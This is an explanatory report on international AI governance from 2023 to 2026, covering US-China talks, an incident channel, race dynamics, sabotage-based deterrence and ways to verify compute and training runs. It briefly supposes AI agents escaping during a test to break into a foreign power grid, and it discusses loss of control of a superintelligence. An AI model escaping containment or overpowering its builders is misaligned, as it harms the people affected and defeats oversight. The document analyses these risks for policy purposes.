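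## 2023–2026: what the United States, China and other governments have agreed

A government can bind every developer on its territory, including those that would never slow down voluntarily. Between 2023 and 2026, governments held several summits on AI's dangers. They agreed to study the dangers, discuss them and warn each other of accidents, but the United States and China did not agree to limit how fast their developers could advance.

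### From Bletchley to joint testing

The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to work together on identifying the risks, but the declaration wasn't legally binding. Several companies published their safety policies just before the summit at the British government's request. On the second day, a smaller group of countries, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

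The British and American governments set up institutes to do this testing. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, again without China. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments couldn't enforce any future limit on dangerous capabilities if their tests gave different results for which models exceed it.

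Government testing has made some products safer. In 2025, American government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But companies give the institutes access voluntarily, and the network can't order anyone to delay a model.

One international AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is meant to be binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention doesn't limit how capable AI systems can be, and countries don't have to apply it to national security.

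At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. The country that seemed less cooperative varied with the year and with what the others were asking it to sign.

### The first talks between the United States and China

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

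In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't a treaty, included no way to check compliance, and didn't require AI companies to change anything. It also didn't cover AI systems that interpret radar or satellite data, which could mislead the people deciding whether to use the weapons.

The statement was still the first limit on AI that the two countries had endorsed together. It was easy to accept, because a country that lets a machine launch its nuclear weapons endangers itself, whatever its rival does. Slowing AI development is harder to agree on, since each country would fall behind if it slowed down and the other didn't.

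### The 2026 meetings and the incident channel

Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). AI was more prominent when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had already discussed it during trade consultations.

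The two governments then agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

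On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. No developer is known to have delayed a model or spent more on safety because of the dialogue.

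The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese electricity company's computers. The Chinese government would see an American attack on its power supply and might retaliate. A quick, believable warning that the attack was an accident could prevent retaliation, even if the two countries did not generally trust each other.

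It is unclear how well the channel would work. Mercer (2026), writing for EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, notes that the governments haven't publicly said who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that reveals what its best model can do, and the other side might suspect that a reported accident was deliberate.

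Crisis calls also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

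When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism.

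The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a separate declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI or repeat the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Putin said the declaration wouldn't force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

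### China's objection to a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. ABC News reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

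The most serious Chinese objection was to the purpose of the slowdown. The Global Times quoted Xin Qiang, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, as saying that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). If the United States slows only as far as its lead allows and tries to keep China behind, China gains little by joining. China would probably need something in return, such as access to technology or a guarantee that the United States wouldn't use its lead against it.

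A state newspaper is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. China hasn't offered to slow down either, and it gains from presenting itself as the reasonable side. But some people close to the government seem to want more talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary at first. She told ABC News that the presidents could help simply by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, because this would give officials political room to work on the details.

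### Trump's opposition to regulation and the British proposal

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed any attempt to "control and stifle" it. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, quote him as saying "globalist" rather than "robust". The first version would rule out strong American laws as well as treaties, while the second would mainly rule out international rules. Either makes a binding limit on AI development unlikely while he is president.

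On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could cover the two countries that matter most, since the United States and China are both in the G20. It is only a proposal and would not limit the pace of AI development, though disclosure and independent checks would help if governments later wanted to do so. For Trump and Xi both to sign it, the agreement may have to be so vague that American and Chinese developers could keep their plans unchanged.

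### Why a race between states may defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. A government is tempted to race if it believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country. The same belief implies three dangers:

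1. **War.** A rival that expects to become permanently powerless has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes.
2. **Loss of control.** An AI that can defeat a major military power could probably also defeat the people who built it, and a race leaves less time to make it safe.
3. **Loss of democracy.** Whoever controls such an AI could overpower the courts, legislature and voters at home.

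These dangers can quickly reduce the value of racing. A bigger prize doesn't always make racing more attractive, because it also gives the loser more to fear, which can make a rival more likely to attack. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival attacks before the leader can finish. If it doesn't, the leader has a 70 percent chance of finishing first. If the leader does finish first, it has a 30 percent chance of losing control of what it has built. The leader then wins safely 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39 percent of the time. If the rival becomes more afraid of losing and the chance of an attack rises to 50 percent, this falls to about 25 percent.

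Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed states would both prefer restraint. They describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the assurance game, rather than as a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument assumes that leaders believe AI is dangerous as well as decisive for world power. But a leader may expect AI to decide who dominates the world and still think that engineers can keep it under control. Trump has said both that the country leading in AI "wins" and that AI's risks are manageable. Two leaders who think this way may race into the trap without recognizing it.

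The advantage from AI might also grow gradually. A country a few months ahead might gain economically and militarily without being able to disarm its rival. Such a lead would be less likely to start a war, so a government could reasonably want it. Finally, a government that can't check what its rival is doing may race even if it accepts every step of Katzke and Futerman's argument.

Under this argument, the value of a leader's precautions depends partly on what its rival fears. Visible precautions give the rival less reason to attack if it mainly fears an accident. But a rival that mainly fears domination would find a perfectly reliable American superintelligence as frightening as an unreliable one, or even more so.

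### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through deterrence. They think a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

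Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. It could then secretly interfere with training runs and, if that failed, launch cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling. Bombing the data center would be a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have many of these abilities, so something like MAIM exists without any agreement. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining what would provoke an attack, building data centers away from cities and making their projects easier for others to inspect. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to strengthen American chip production.

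An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't depend on goodwill. A reckless state that would break a treaty might still hold back to protect an expensive data center.

But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterward, whereas AI progress is gradual and largely invisible, and sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Each side must therefore guess when the other is getting too close. Attacking too early could start an unnecessary war, and waiting too long could make the attack useless.

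Sabotage may also achieve little. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, a country that lost one of ten equal data centers would see its research slow by only about 5 percent. Losing five would slow it by 29 percent. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the model could be stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require a perfectly clear line, because countries have often deterred each other with threats that left some doubt about what would trigger them. This is true, but such threats have also led to crises, and an AI crisis might leave leaders less time to work out what the other side intends. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centers, which would weaken the deterrent and make inspections harder.

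### What inspectors would have to check

In Gan's two-country model, inspections deterred cheating only if inspectors had at least about a one-in-three chance of catching a violation in time. Nobody knows whether real inspectors could achieve this, because no country has tried.

**Chips** are the easiest place to start. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. They could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Virginia gets the answer 10 milliseconds after sending the question, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in China.

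But counting new chips doesn't reveal those already sold or smuggled. China also makes its own chips, and it would have to let inspectors into its factories for those to be counted.

**Large data centers** are hard to hide. A modern AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, about what 115,000 American homes use. Satellites can detect the construction, cooling equipment and power lines. But a site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit into an ordinary industrial building. A government might also run a secret project in a data center that it claimed was serving customers.

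**Training runs** require a closer look at what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it doesn't reveal them.
2. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read the fingerprints.
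3. The developer shows records of how it trained the model.
4. The inspectors repeat small parts of the training and check that they get the same fingerprints.

If a secret run uses 1 percent of the chips and inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent chance of checking at least one chip used in the run. This works only for chips the inspectors know about.

As training methods improve, a fixed limit on computing power would also soon allow models it was meant to prevent. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 80,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in two years. Training is also becoming harder to tell from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers.

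**Internal use of models** is the hardest to check. A company might stop training but still use its existing model to design better algorithms, write code or plan the next model. From outside, its data centers would look the same as if they were serving customers. Inspectors would need records of what the models were doing, regular conversations with staff and protection for employees who report violations. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this inside a company. Governments would find it much harder to admit a rival's inspectors, especially to military projects. Someone could also copy the model to a site the inspectors didn't know about.

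Researchers disagree somewhat about how close the technology is. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that others would need about one or two years of research and development. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues were more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found six largely independent ways to check compliance:

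- one uses security features built into the chips
- two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips
- three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs

A cheater would have to defeat all six. If each caught only 20 percent of violations and they really were independent, together they would catch 74 percent. But Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

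Inspections can also expose secrets. A monitoring device that collects enough data to prove a violation might also collect enough to help a rival copy the model. One solution is to analyze the data inside the inspected site, on equipment that both sides have examined, and release only a simple answer, such as whether the run stayed below the limit. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, so engineers would need to spend some time developing it and trying to break into it before an agreement depended on it.

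### What rivals can share safely

Governments can cooperate on safety without a treaty. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can do so without trusting China, sharing its own best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

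Some safety research would also make a rival's AI more powerful. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They asked whether cooperation on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They considered two areas especially suitable:

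- **Verification methods.** Both sides need to understand the equipment in order to trust it, and knowing how to count chips or check a training record doesn't make a model much more capable.
- **Shared procedures.** Governments can agree on how to report an incident or carry out an audit without revealing how their models work.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share safely. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are difficult, and developers can train a model to do better on it. Two governments could still share general advice on designing such tests while keeping the questions secret. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could therefore be fairly safe or quite risky, depending on how much detail the governments share.

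Methods for making models follow instructions are harder still, because they can help a repressive government as well as a careless company.

Nuclear rivals have faced similar choices. In the early 1960s the United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. An American official described the idea publicly in 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Knowing about the lock didn't help the Soviets build a better bomb, and the United States was safer if no Soviet officer could launch a nuclear weapon without permission. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that complicated safety technology is harder to share, because experts have to work closely together and may reveal secrets. Many AI safety methods are probably closer to the complicated kind.

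### Two arms-control treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that bitter rivals can accept thorough inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country. The treaty worked for many years, but the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

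The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole type of weapon but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk.

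The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, but this didn't persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making such weapons in secret. A leader's restraint may have little influence on a rival that can't confirm it.

| | Intermediate-range missiles | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
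|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Large missiles, launchers and factories | Very little, since small laboratories are enough | Large data centers, but not models or methods |
| Civilian uses | None | Medicine and farming use the same equipment | Most industries |
| What counts as a violation | Having any such missile | Having germs for a hostile purpose | Probably exceeding an agreed amount or using a model in a forbidden way |
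| Inspections | Frequent and on site | None | None agreed |

The missile treaty had a simple rule, covered objects that inspectors could count, and had to satisfy only two countries. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles wouldn't have decided a war. A secret AI project might be decisive if superintelligence is as powerful as the governments in Katzke and Futerman's account of a race believe. An AI agreement would then need better and faster inspections than the missile treaty had.

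In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker concluded that governments could make checking large AI projects no harder than the verification problems arms control has handled before, but only if they prepared. He recommended developing inspection methods that protect secrets and building a partial system early, so that governments could expand it quickly once they had the political will. Large data centers are the natural place to begin because, like missiles, they are large objects that inspectors can count. Algorithms and copied models are harder to track because, like germs, they are easy to reproduce and hide, and they become more important as developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips.
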